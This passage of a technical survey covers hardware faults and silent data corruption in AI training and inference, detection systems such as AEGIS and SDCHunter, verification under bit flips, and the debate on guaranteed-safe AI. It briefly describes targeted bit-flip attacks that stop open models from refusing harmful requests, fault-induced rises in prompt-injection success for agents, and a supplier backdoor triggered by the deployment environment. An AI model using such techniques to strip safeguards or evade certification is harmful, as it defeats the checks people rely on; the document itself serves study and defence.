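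Both studies found that the layer that compresses the result of a feed-forward block is especially sensitive. Huang and colleagues suggest that compression concentrates the error. Xie and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to the normalisation step that follows both this layer and the output layer of attention, another weak point in their tests. The step rescales all the numbers in a vector by their typical size, so one huge error distorts the scale and changes every number. The increases in the table come from faults in the less sensitive components that compute the keys and values, at simulated voltages of 0.72 and 0.70 V instead of the normal 0.9 V.

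An average over Liu and Chen's 500 trials would be misleading, because most trials left the perplexity close to normal but 5.2% ended in collapse, with a perplexity as high as 6,442. They flipped 0.03% of the bits, which damages about one 8-bit weight in 400. That fault rate is extreme, so the 5.2% is not an estimate of the risk in a data centre. But when Liu and Chen traced some of the collapses, they found single flips that could cause the same damage on their own. The affected weights multiplied unusually large intermediate values, which amplified the error.

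All the figures from Huang and colleagues apply only to cases where a fault has occurred. They do not measure the risk for an ordinary user, whose question will almost never coincide with a random bit flip.

### Are random flips a fair test?

Experience in large fleets suggests that permanent defects can be hard to detect. The GPUs that disrupted ByteDance's training failed repeatedly, often only for certain operations or values, and standard tests missed most of them. Most injection studies, however, assume that faults occur at random and then disappear. Xie and colleagues leave out permanent defects on the grounds that they are relatively easy to detect.

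Real errors can also differ from a single flipped bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), a study of error patterns on a production-class GPU, found that fewer than 40% of the bit-flip errors affected only one bit. Many other errors replaced a value with zero, and about 1% produced NaN or infinity. Low bits flipped more often than high ones. An experiment that flips one random bit therefore hits the dangerous exponent bits too often, but it misses errors that damage several bits. It is not clear which distortion matters more.

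In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed attempt to inject realistic permanent faults. They used the circuit design of NVIDIA's H100 GPU to simulate defects, and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong results. For example, a defect in a matrix unit might damage the same bit in a small square of numbers, while one in the cache might damage a whole row. They reproduced such patterns on one of 16 GPUs while training GPT-2 models with 124 and 355 million parameters, in 7,664 complete runs.

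Depending on the model and number format, between 57% and 76% of the runs ended with perplexity within 1% of the fault-free value of 28.54. Faults in up to 1% of the steps had no measurable effect on perplexity. In half precision with a fault in every step, the median perplexity was 28.58, but the worst 5% of runs reached 192.4 or more.

Tyagi and colleagues describe four ways hardware faults can affect training. In the mildest, the loss jumps occasionally and then recovers. In another, NaNs become so frequent that training no longer recovers and the loss keeps rising. The loss can also settle above its normal level without any NaNs, or look normal while the parameters drift. An experiment with a single temporary fault would show only the mildest effect, which may be why such experiments tend to conclude that training is robust. Some runs with normal perplexity also did worse on two language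 tests, so measuring perplexity alone is not enough to detect damage.

The results for different number formats are harder to interpret. For the smaller model, the runs ended as follows, in percent:

| Format | Normal perplexity | Changed perplexity | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half precision | 72.3 | 11.0 | 16.7 |
| bfloat16 | 66.8 | 6.3 | 26.9 |
| 8-bit floating point | 57.6 | 0.5 | 41.9 |

Tyagi and colleagues rank the 8-bit format as the most resilient and half precision as the least, because runs that finish in the 8-bit format rarely produce a bad model. Huang and colleagues rank half precision above bfloat16 for inference. The two studies agree, however, if resilience is measured by the share of runs that end normally. The better measure depends on the purpose, since a crash wastes time, while a silently damaged model may go into use.

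Even this experiment does not fully reproduce a real defect. The simulation derives its error patterns from real training data, but the steps in which the fault appears are chosen at random. On a real chip, whether the fault appears may depend on the numbers in the calculation, as it did on Facebook's faulty core. If random faults spoil one answer in a million, asking again will almost certainly give the correct answer, but a defect triggered by particular values could spoil the answer to the same question every time. An average over a test set would hardly show such a defect.

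### Do faults change safety behaviour?

The studies of accidental faults described so far report loss, perplexity or accuracy. None measures a safety property, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests or whether a robustness certificate still holds.

*How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as by sending messages or making payments. In each faulty run, the researchers flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight, because common memory protection corrects single flips. They tested two safety-related properties: how often an agent obeyed malicious instructions hidden in the material it read (prompt injection), and how often it took a harmful action in a scenario that tempted it to. The figures are percentages.

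| Behaviour | Model | Without fault | With fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection succeeds | Qwen3.6-27B | 32.7 | 32.5 |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| | Granite4.1-30B | 51.3 | 49.7 |
| Harmful action | Qwen3.6-27B | 33.3 | 42.2 |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| | Granite4.1-30B | 5.6 | 4.5 |

On average, the faults hardly changed how often prompt injection succeeded. Harmful actions became more frequent in one model and slightly less frequent in the other two. Even with a hundred runs in each group, chance could easily produce a difference of nine percentage points. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics.

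A single fault can have a much larger effect than the average suggests. The researchers took one random fault that had led to a successful attack on Qwen3.6-27B and repeated all the prompt-injection tests with it. The attacks' success rate rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% in tests that simulate the messaging service Slack. The agent completed 58% of its ordinary tasks with the fault and 56% without it. This shows that an accidental fault can weaken security without reducing performance on ordinary tasks, but not how common such faults are, because the researchers selected this one for its effect.

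Some other faults made agents act wrongly without any obvious sign. In a smart-home test, the share of correct answers fell from 75.6% to 71.4%, and some of the wrong answers were fluent, valid commands with the wrong content. More obvious failures included endless repetition of one token, from which no agent recovered. Agents sometimes corrected commands that had failed because of their format. Qwen3.6-27B still completed the task in about a quarter of the runs with such a malformed command.

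Attackers can also cause faults deliberately. Researchers have shown that memory disturbance, a physical weakness of memory chips, can corrupt a model's parameters on a GPU. A few chosen bit flips do far more harm than the same number of random ones. In *PrisonBreak* (2024), between 5 and 25 flips were enough to stop five families of open models from refusing harmful requests, while leaving them useful for other tasks. *FATCAT* (2026) describes temporary, physically induced faults that also suppressed refusal. An ordinary accuracy test could miss such a change, and a proof about the original parameters would not apply to the altered ones.

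## What can be guaranteed or checked when the hardware may be faulty?

A verifier can prove that a property survives every fault in a stated set, such as one flipped bit in one weight. So far, this works only for small networks. For larger models, a program can check its own results while it runs, or engineers can repeat a computation and compare the results.

### A proof that allows for flipped bits

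If a bit flips in a stored weight, the chip runs a different network from the one the verifier analysed, and the certificate no longer applies. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BFAVerifier, a tool that tries to prove that the predicted class stays the same for every input in a region and every way of flipping up to a given number of bits in any one parameter.

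The tool handles networks that store their parameters as 4-bit or 8-bit integers, which limits how far a flip can move a value. For example, an 8-bit weight of 85 is 01010101 in binary, and the highest bit counts as −128. Flipping that bit gives −43, while flipping any one of the other seven gives a number from 21 to 117.

There are 162 ways to flip between one and four bits of an 8-bit parameter, so a network with 129,900 parameters has about 21 million altered versions. Rather than verify each one separately, BFAVerifier covers many at once. For the weight of 85 and a single flip, it replaces the weight with the range from 21 to 117 and runs bound propagation, then does the same for −43. If the resulting bounds are too wide, it splits the range in half and tries again. A mixed-integer solver then checks the parameters that are still in doubt. In a test on samples of 8-bit parameters, bound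 propagation with ranges took about 15 GPU-hours, compared with 488 for checking the altered networks one by one.

In the main tests, each task combined one network, one set of permitted inputs and a limit of one, two or four flips in a single parameter. The tool had an hour per task.

| Networks | Tasks | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 6 layers of 50 neurons | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |
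| MNIST, 3 or 5 layers of 10 to 50 neurons (8-bit, one flip, unaltered images) | 120 | 51 | 69 | 0 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 100 neurons | 360 | 316 | 10 | 34 |
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 neurons | 360 | 296 | 10 | 54 |

The ACAS Xu result is the most worrying. Zhang and colleagues chose only properties they could prove for the undamaged networks, yet damage to a single parameter could break the property in 133 of 165 tasks. A proof about an intact network is therefore weak evidence about the same network with a memory fault. However, bound propagation alone showed that, on average, between 98.0% and 99.9% of the parameters were safe, depending on the property, so an operator could concentrate on protecting the rest.

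The method covers only a narrow set of faults. Allowing two parameters to change at once would mean considering 8.4 billion pairs in the larger MNIST network. Zhang and colleagues also ran the method on networks with up to six million parameters, but checked only a sample of the parameters in each layer. They leave to future work networks with single-precision weights, where a bit flip in the exponent does far more damage. The tool accounts for rounding when it propagates bounds, but its final step uses a floating-point solver, whose rounding errors can still lead to a false proof.

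More importantly, the proof covers damage to stored parameters, not errors in calculation. A defective multiplier gives wrong results even when every weight is intact.

### A checksum for matrix multiplication

Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and there is a cheap way to check it. The row sums of a product AB must equal A multiplied by the row sums of B. If **1** is a column of ones, this is the identity

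(AB)**1** = A(B**1**)

Take A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]:

1. The product AB is [[19, 22], [43, 50]], and its row sums are 41 and 93.
2. The row sums of B are 11 and 15. Multiplying A by them gives 1·11 + 2·15 = 41 and 3·11 + 4·15 = 93.

Suppose one bit flips and the chip returns 86 instead of 22. The first row of the product then adds up to 105 instead of 41. This mismatch shows that the error is in the first row, and a similar check on the columns would place it in the second column.

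Multiplying two n × n matrices by the standard method takes n³ multiplications, and the check adds only n². With n = 4,096, the check adds one multiplication for every 4,096. It misses errors that cancel within a row, such as a result of 20 and 21 instead of 19 and 22. It also misses errors that were already in A or B, because both sides of the comparison use the same inputs.

With integers the two sums match exactly, but in floating point they usually differ slightly even on a healthy chip, so the program has to tolerate some difference. In bfloat16 the difference can be large. Between 256 and 512, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 2 apart, so rounding can change each entry of the product by up to 1, and the sum of 1,000 correct entries can easily be off by 20. A tolerance high enough to avoid frequent false alarms would therefore hide a fault that changes one entry by 15.

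### AEGIS: a cheap check first, confirmation later

Lei and colleagues avoided this problem in AEGIS, the system that checks ByteDance's training runs. AEGIS calculates the row sums from the single-precision totals inside the matrix units, before the chip rounds them to bfloat16.

This makes the check far more sensitive. When Lei and colleagues injected errors about as large as the usual rounding difference between the two single-precision sums, the check detected 98% of them. The same check on the rounded bfloat16 values detected none, and it detected injected errors reliably only when they were about 10,000 times as large.

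AEGIS uses another identity for attention. In the forward pass, each token receives information from other tokens in shares that add up to 1. The backward pass sends the token's gradient back in the same shares, so the total gradient must stay the same. If the gradients of two tokens are 3 and 10, and their shares are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8), the results are 3.5 and 9.5. Both pairs add up to 13. An error in the shares usually makes the totals differ, so comparing them also checks several earlier calculations.

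Even with these improvements, a mismatch does not prove that the hardware is faulty, so AEGIS works in two stages. While training continues, the first stage compares the sums with a tolerance that adapts to recent differences. If a difference is too large, AEGIS saves the most suspicious row and the few other values needed to recalculate it. The second stage repeats that calculation later, when the GPU would otherwise be waiting for data from other GPUs. AEGIS reports a fault only if the two results differ in at least one bit.

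AEGIS also checks calculations that training already repeats. To save memory, the software discards intermediate values after the forward pass and recomputes them for the backward pass. AEGIS reduces each set of values to a short fingerprint and compares the two. This requires no tolerance, because a healthy GPU running deterministic code must produce the same bits both times. It also covers simpler operations for which AEGIS has no checksum. These comparisons detected 12 of the 18 incidents AEGIS found in production.

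The system slowed production training by 0.86%, partly because it applied the checksums to a sample of the calculations. Without sampling, the average slowdown was about 1.6% with row sums alone and 2.4% with row and column sums.

The number of faults AEGIS misses is harder to estimate. It detected all eight faulty GPUs in a test with ten training runs on each, and no single type of check would have found all eight. But these GPUs had all shown silent corruption before, so the test does not measure how many unknown faulty GPUs AEGIS would miss. AEGIS also warns when one GPU's checksum difference is far larger than those of other GPUs doing the same work. Of 21 such warnings, 11 came from GPUs with reproducible faults, and three came early in training and were probably false alarms.

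Something other than hardware can also cause a confirmed mismatch. In one case, a software bug wrote data to the wrong place in memory, so the repeated calculation gave a different result.

### Replaying a training run to find the faulty machine

AEGIS checks training continuously. SDCHunter, the other ByteDance system, starts when engineers notice something suspicious, such as a sudden jump in the loss. It then replays part of the training run to find which of thousands of GPUs is responsible.

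A large training job usually consists of many groups of machines. Each group holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different part of the data. Zheng and colleagues use these copies to check each other:

1. SDCHunter returns to the last saved state of the model, divides the groups into two halves and gives both halves the same data.
2. It compares short fingerprints of the values that pass from one stage of the model to the next. Matching groups should produce identical fingerprints.
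3. If two groups disagree, a third group on spare healthy machines shows which one is wrong. Operators remove the faulty group, and training resumes on the other machines.
4. SDCHunter replays the suspicious step on the faulty group and a healthy one, comparing all intermediate values. The first difference identifies the defective GPU.

Comparing everything from the start would be too slow, because fingerprinting after every operation added 684% to the running time. Fingerprinting at communication boundaries added about 4%. In production, the first three steps take fewer than 100 training steps and less than an hour. The last takes up to another hour but does not delay the training job.

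The comparison works only if healthy machines give bit-identical results. Otherwise, ordinary rounding differences look like hardware faults. When a network link fails, for example, the communication software may combine gradients from different GPUs in a different order. Zheng and colleagues found that this alone changed the loss noticeably. Moving a job from 64 to 128 GPUs changed the loss more than a defective GPU did.

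ByteDance therefore trains with fixed random seeds, deterministic kernels and a fixed order of communication. These settings must also be active during the original run, because the replay has to repeat exactly what happened when the error occurred. Zheng and colleagues report that the settings changed the time per training step by less than 0.01% and reduced debugging time by 70%.

This slows computation much less than the batch-invariant kernels used for language-model inference do, probably because a replay uses the same batches as the original run, so its kernels don't have to give the same result for different batch sizes. ByteDance also rewrote several kernels for this purpose, so a company that relied only on standard deterministic settings might lose more speed.

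SDCHunter detected 91% of the faults that Zheng and colleagues injected, on average three training steps after they occurred. Monitoring the loss detected only 16%. The paper also reports that SDCHunter covers 100% of confirmed defective GPUs in production, but that figure is less informative because SDCHunter probably identified those GPUs in the first place.

The method cannot resolve cases where every copy of the model is corrupted in the same way, though this is unlikely when defects are independent. A bigger limitation is that somebody has to notice a problem first. Most of the incidents AEGIS found caused no visible failure, so they would probably not have triggered a replay.

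### Running every operation twice

Checksums rely on properties of particular operations. Liao, Ainsworth and colleagues (2025) state in *A Deep Technical Review of nZDC Fault Tolerance* that the only generic techniques for detecting one-time or intermittent errors in processors execute each instruction twice and compare the results. In principle, this doubles the work.

*SpareTrain* (2026) reduces the overhead of duplicate execution in language-model training. Like AEGIS, it uses values that the software already computes twice, and it does much of the remaining duplicate work while GPUs are idle. On up to 32 NVIDIA H200 GPUs, executing every operation twice added 3% to 14% overhead compared with unprotected training. The system's throughput was 12% to 35% higher than that of straightforward duplication. These figures may not hold for clusters with thousands of GPUs, where idle time can differ.

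A system can also repeat only the most sensitive operations. Xia and colleagues found that errors in attention's queries and keys are hard to notice but leave lasting damage, so their system computes queries and keys twice. For the rest of the forward pass, it checks whether the size of the values on one GPU grows unusually compared with the other GPUs.

In the backward pass, the same system is designed to make faults less harmful instead of detecting them. Most gradients are so small that a flipped exponent bit tends to enlarge them. Multiplying the loss by a suitable power of two enlarges all the gradients, so more of the important exponent bits are 1. A flip then usually makes the gradient smaller, which does less damage. The whole system slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%. In tests with injected faults on two small models, training stayed close to normal, even at fault rates that made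 unprotected training fail.

Xia and colleagues assume that a fault will not affect both calculations in the same way. This is reasonable for a random bit flip but not for every permanent defect. Google's faulty encryption core, for example, would have passed a check on the same core. Repeating the calculation on another chip avoids this problem but requires moving the inputs to that chip and getting bit-identical results from both chips.

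### Why the same chip can disagree with itself

Repeating an instruction on the same chip reveals permanent defects surprisingly often. In *ITHICA*, Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) present a tool that inserts a second copy of an instruction into a program and compares the two results. They developed it for testing processors in data centres, not GPUs.

The tool relies on the difference between consistent and inconsistent errors. A consistent error gives the same wrong result whenever an instruction receives particular inputs. An inconsistent error also depends on what else the chip is doing. Vavelidou and colleagues argue that the defects most likely to escape factory tests cause inconsistent errors, because a test would have to recreate that activity as well as the inputs.

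They demonstrate this with a simulated processor in which one signal is permanently stuck. The signal indicates that a multiplication's input is ready. The first multiplication starts before its input has arrived from memory and uses zero instead. By the time an identical multiplication follows, the input has arrived, so the result is correct even though the defect is still present.

ITHICA can use almost any program as a test because it doesn't require a known correct result. Ordinary tests usually compare a program's final output with a known result, which is difficult if the program uses several threads or communicates over a network. ITHICA can also show which instruction failed.

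Vavelidou and colleagues ran ITHICA on more than 3,000 Google servers that were known or suspected to be defective, and it detected 100 of them. Many of the suspected servers may have been healthy, so these numbers don't give ITHICA's detection rate. ITHICA's checks detected 39% more defective servers than the final output checks in the same programs, and 69% more than SiliFuzz, a tool that automatically generates short tests.

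Short tests seem to be a poor way to find such defects. Only one of the defective servers that Vavelidou and colleagues analysed failed when they tested single instructions. The others failed only during longer sequences, some only during complete programs. ITHICA cannot detect consistent errors, so checks against known results are still needed.

### Theorems, detection rates and probabilities

BFAVerifier can prove that a network's predicted class stays the same for every permitted input, provided that any fault flips at most a given number of bits in one stored parameter. The proof holds however common such faults are, but only evidence from real hardware can show whether faults meet that condition. Many do not, including the calculation errors that disrupted training at ByteDance.

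The detection claims in AEGIS, SDCHunter and ITHICA depend on which faults the researchers tested. Injecting faults gives a clear detection rate, such as SDCHunter's 91%, but injected faults may not resemble real defects. Tests on defective hardware avoid this problem, but researchers can include only hardware they already know to be faulty. A run without an alarm is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the hardware worked correctly.

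A checksum comes closest to combining a guarantee with a check. With exact integers, it is guaranteed to detect any single wrong entry in a matrix product, as long as the check itself runs correctly. In floating point, errors below the tolerance can go unnoticed, and sampling leaves some products unchecked.

Repeating a computation on a second chip and comparing the answers makes an unnoticed error less likely. Suppose each chip independently gives a wrong answer once in a million times. Both will be wrong about once in a trillion times, and the error will go unnoticed only if their wrong answers match. This calculation assumes that the chips' errors are independent. If a compiler bug produced the same faulty kernel for both chips, they could give the same wrong answer every time.

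## Which levels must a safety guarantee about an AI system cover?

A safety guarantee about a whole AI system must cover every level from the stated property down to the chip, even if only by stating an assumption. A correct compiler and a faultless chip do not help if the proven property was not the one people needed. Developers of verified software have had this problem for much longer than researchers who verify neural networks, so there is some evidence about where guarantees fail.

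### Where verified software failed

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that manages memory and keeps programs apart. Its developers proved that its C code does what the specification says. On some chips they also proved that the compiled program matches the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what users still have to trust. On ARM chips this includes about 340 lines of assembly code, about 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and the hardware itself. If the hardware is faulty or a cosmic ray changes the memory, the proof's predictions no longer apply.

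Such a list helps people know where to look for problems, but it is hard to make complete. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, give the example of row-hammer attacks, which change memory cells without writing to them. Proofs about software had implicitly assumed that this cannot happen. The attack leaves the theorems true but makes them inapplicable to the real machine. Meier and Liu (2024), in *seL4 as a CPU Driver*, argue that seL4's hardware assumptions do not match modern chips, which they describe as collections of components running untrustworthy firmware.

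CompCert, the C compiler with a machine-checked proof, also had bugs outside its verified part. Around 2010, researchers tested eleven C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs. In CompCert they found six errors that silently produced wrong code, all in the unverified stage that first processes the C program. One affected program checked whether −1 is at most 1 or 0 and wrongly returned "no". Two other bugs arose because CompCert's formal description of a chip left out the maximum size of a number in an instruction. The researchers found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation stages in about six years of processor time, while every other compiler had bugs in its optimisation stages.

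Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months examining three verified systems that keep data consistent across several servers. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the system to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed because its developers assumed that one read from the network returns a complete request |
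| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept incorrect programs |
| Specification | 2 | The specification did not rule out carrying out a duplicated request twice |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools typically had only a few hundred lines. All three systems were research prototypes. Fonseca and colleagues did not look for bugs in the operating system or the hardware, so the counts probably understate problems at those levels. In both studies, the verified parts were reliable, and failures were concentrated where those parts met unverified ones. In a neural network, the corresponding places are the code that prepares the inputs, the exporter, the kernels and the code that uses the outputs.

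### From the network to the world

A network receives numbers without units, so a proof about it says nothing about the world until somebody connects the two. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, give a complete example. A car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide in a changing crosswind. At each step, a sensor measures the car's distance from the middle with an error of at most 0.25 metres. The wind speed changes by at most 1 metre per step, and a network adjusts the car's sideways velocity. The proof that the car never leaves the road has three parts:

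1. Let x be the current sensor reading, y the previous one and c the network's adjustment. The proof assistant Agda shows that the car stays on the road if |c + 2x − y| < 1.25 for all readings within 3.25 metres of the middle.
2. The program rescales each reading to a number between 0 and 1 before passing it to the network. The tool Vehicle translates the condition in metres into one about the rescaled numbers.
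3. A neural network verifier proves that the trained network satisfies the translated condition.

The limit of 1.25 follows from a short calculation. Without an adjustment or a change in the wind, the car would move as far sideways in the next step as it did in the last. If e and e′ are the errors in x and y, and w is the change in the wind, the next position is

(c + 2x − y) − 2e + e′ + w

The part in brackets has an absolute value below 1.25, the sensor errors add at most 0.75 and the wind adds at most 1, so the car stays less than 3 metres from the middle. If a gust changes the wind speed by 2, the proof about the network is still correct, but the car may leave the road.

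The second part is easy to underestimate. The rescaling is z = (x + 4)/8, so the verifier has to prove that

|c + 16z₁ − 8z₂ − 4| < 1.25

where z₁ and z₂ are the rescaled current and previous readings. This formula no longer mentions metres, and an expert on cars could easily overlook a mistake in it. For an image network, it might have tens of thousands of variables. Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical method for this step the *embedding gap*. Network verifiers cannot reason about arbitrary code that prepares the inputs, and the formulas are too large for people to handle in a proof assistant.

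Sometimes the translation is inexact even without a mistake. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an input that can only be "yes" or "no", which a program encodes as 1 and 0. Treating every such value as a separate case soon takes too much computation, so the verifier usually checks the whole interval from 0 to 1. It may then reject a network because of its behavior at 0.97, an input value that has no meaning.

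Nobody has precisely defined the set of images a camera can produce, so specifications usually cover small regions around known examples. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study in which accuracy varied by 6% once the comparison included camera noise and image processing. Rounding changes an ordinary image classifier's results far less, so a certificate that accounts for every rounding error can still leave out the larger variation from cameras and image processing.

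### Seven levels and what can cover them

The following table starts with what people want from the system and ends with the setting in which it operates.

| Level | What a proof about the network assumes | What can cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The stated property is the one people need | Review by experts, tests of the specification |
| Link between inputs and the world | Sensors and input processing stay within their stated limits | A proof of the translation, measured sensor limits, monitoring |
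| Real-arithmetic network | The verifier is correct | A small, separate program that checks the verifier's proof |
| Floating-point program | Rounding does not break the property | A rounding bound, or verification of the program itself |
| Compiled kernels and serving setup | The program computes what the verifier analysed | Proven compiler steps, fixed kernels, tests of the live service |
| Hardware | Every operation returns the right result | Checksums, repetition on another chip, proofs for limited faults |
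| Surrounding system | Other components use the output as intended | A proof about the whole system, a backup controller, limits on actions |

Existing tools cover only parts of this table. Cordeiro and colleagues compared eight of them, and none addressed both the embedding gap and the implementation gap between the verified file and the running program. Only Vehicle addressed the embedding gap, while six others addressed at least part of the implementation gap. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the verification competition, addressed neither.

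### Proving, leaving room and monitoring

Some researchers want to verify the program that actually runs, which leaves the fewest assumptions. This has worked for the seL4 microkernel, which has several thousand lines of code. Neural networks are harder, because exact methods for floating-point programs still fail on all but very small networks. Even running an exact model of the arithmetic can be slow. George and colleagues timed one stage in the training of a small controller. It took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with its bit-level model of single precision, or about 80,000 times as long.

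Another approach is to prove a slightly stricter limit than necessary, which leaves a margin for errors from lower levels. In the car example, developers could prove a limit of 1.24 metres instead of 1.25, leaving a centimetre for everything the proof ignores. Rounding errors in a small, ordinarily trained network in single precision should use only a tiny fraction of that. But the method works only if developers know how large the error could be. A certifier can calculate an upper limit on rounding errors for a particular network, but a compiler bug or a flipped exponent bit can cause an error larger than any reasonable margin.

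The remaining approach is to state the assumptions and check them while the system runs. TorchLean states such assumptions for GPU kernels. If developers have tested a kernel against its formal definition but have not proved that it matches, TorchLean records the match as an assumption.

In the car example, the stated limits could be checked against the next sensor reading. If they hold, that reading differs from c + 2x − y by at most 2 metres. A larger difference means that the sensor or the wind has exceeded its limit, though the check may come too late to keep the car on the road.

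The program can also check |c + 2x − y| < 1.25 before it applies an adjustment. If the check fails, it can use c = y − 2x instead, which makes the expression zero. This protects the car against a wrong output from the network, whether a backdoor, a compiler or a faulty chip caused it. The check must run correctly, but it is much easier to verify than a network.

This works for only some properties. A program can evaluate the car's condition immediately because that condition concerns one output at a time, but a single output cannot show whether robustness holds for all the inputs in a ball.

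### The debate about guaranteed-safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that powerful AI systems should come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which has three components. A *world model* describes how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* says which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. In the car example, the world model contains the equations and limits for the wind and the sensor, and the specification is that the car stays on the road.

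The proposed guarantee covers the AI together with its hardware and other software. It also requires the world model to include every future effect relevant to the specification. A proof that covers only the network in real arithmetic would therefore not meet the definition.

Dalrymple and colleagues' main argument is that tests can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results also depend on the test conditions. Even if conditions stay the same, a self-driving car would have to travel about three million miles without intervention to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below one per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that one million miles would make this probable, but a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of traveling that far without a failure.

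Some people who want AI systems to be proved safe point to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with fewer than 0.4% per decade after engineers understood the theory better. This supports using mathematical models, but not necessarily requiring proofs. As Murray and van Oorschot point out, civil engineers rely on mathematics without calling a bridge's safety "proved".

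Nora Ammann, one of the paper's authors, responds to the main objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She names Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantial critics. The central objection is that proofs apply to formal models, while the greatest dangers involve people, biology and other things that nobody can model precisely. Sceptics cite the Perseverance mission, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal methods to rule out certain design errors in the lander's computer system, but they did not prove that the landing would succeed or that no transistor would fail. Self-driving cars also have no proof that they will never crash, although such a proof would be worth a lot of money.

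Ammann replies that a world model can be useful without being exact. A model that assumes only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees is sound if the real temperature does stay below 50. Similarly, the car's model assumes a limit on how fast the wind changes, but does not predict the wind. She also proposes monitoring the system and switching to a simpler backup controller when observations contradict the model. Martinez Suñe adds that the specification may contain probabilities, so a guarantee need not rule out all failures.

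These replies answer the claim that every guarantee needs a perfect model, but they do not show that anyone can find useful limits for human behaviour. Ammann accepts much of this, and considers the approach suitable for electricity grids or supply chains but not for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety.

Hatfield-Dodds supports verified software but says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that it is no substitute for work on AI safety. In a comment on Ammann's essay, he complains that advocates cite narrow, well-understood applications when discussing whether guarantees are feasible, but powerful general AI when explaining why they are necessary. That criticism seems fair. His argument that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless is less convincing. The car's guarantee holds only while the wind stays within the assumed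 limit, so monitoring the wind makes the guarantee more useful. His objection does show that "guaranteed safe" is a misleading name for a system whose assumptions can fail.

Steve Omohundro, also a co-author of the paper, replies in the same discussion that proofs about large language models are probably impractical. He would instead put a *gatekeeper* between the AI and the world. The AI would have to supply a proof that a proposed action meets the specification, and the gatekeeper would check the proof before allowing the action. The AI could then run any computation on any hardware, because an error would at worst produce a proof that the gatekeeper rejects.

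The British research agency ARIA has funded work on this idea since 2024. It originally wanted to train specialised AI systems to write models and proofs, but general AI models improved so quickly that this no longer seemed worthwhile, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) reports that the agency moved £18 million from this training to verification tools. The programme had also hoped for international agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers, but Ammann now considers timely agreement less likely. The first applications focus on cybersecurity.

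Better AI reduces the work of producing proofs, which weakens the objection that formal verification is too laborious. Connecting a proof to reality remains a problem. As Ammann notes, people must still audit the specifications and assumptions. A regulator also needs a reason to believe that the proof concerns the system in use.

### Attackers, margins and stakes

Few applications need protection at every level. If a company trains its own network to sort product photographs and runs it in single precision, a proof about rounding would bring little benefit, because a robustness certificate will probably hold despite rounding errors.

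If the company instead buys the network from a supplier who is paid only if the network passes certification, the supplier could plant a backdoor that responds to the deployment environment. The certificate would then have to cover the compiled program. When failures are accidental, a developer can concentrate on the most likely ones, but an attacker can deliberately cause a rare one.

The margin depends on the property as well as the network. The varying answers about Richard Feynman that Thinking Machines Lab collected would have broken a guarantee that the model always produces the same words, but not a guarantee that it gives a correct birthplace, since "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct. Many safety properties are probably more like the birthplace guarantee, because a model can refuse a dangerous request in many ways. But "gives a correct birthplace" and "refuses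 a dangerous request" are much harder to state formally than "produces these words".

The consequences of a failure matter too. Suppose errors from rounding, compilation and hardware together spoil one decision in a million. If the product sorter already mislabels 2% of its photographs, these errors raise that rate only to about 2.0001%. A controller that makes one decision per second would suffer such an error about every 280 hours, which is far too often if one wrong decision can cause a crash.

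### An aircraft controller

The networks in ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance benchmark, are small enough to study at every level. Engineers of the collision-avoidance software wrote nine properties for it, so at least part of the specification comes from people who know the subject. The inputs are physical measurements, and a verifier can allow for sensor errors by widening the input ranges.

The lower levels also look manageable. Each hidden layer has 50 neurons, so most sums have about 50 terms. By the standard bound, rounding in single precision changes such a sum by at most about 3 × 10⁻⁶ times the sum of its terms' absolute values. The network can run on one ordinary processor with a fixed order of addition, and a verified compiler such as CompCert could translate the code. Running such a small network on a second processor as well would take little extra computing power.

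Protection against hardware faults is worthwhile here because damage to a single stored parameter could break most of the properties that Zhang and colleagues tested on quantized versions of these networks. Error-correcting memory and regular comparison of the stored parameters with a clean copy would address this fault, and a second processor would address errors in calculation.

The upper levels are harder to cover. The tools in the 2026 competition refuted about a quarter of the instances, so the benchmark networks do not satisfy all the rules. Even a network that did could contribute to a collision, because the rules concern single decisions and a collision depends on a sequence of decisions, the movement of both aircraft and the pilot's response. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a separate field, with its own annual competition, that verifies networks together with equations for the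 physical system. A guarantee for the aircraft would need a proof of this kind as well as the checks on the program and the chip.

### A language model on thousands of chips

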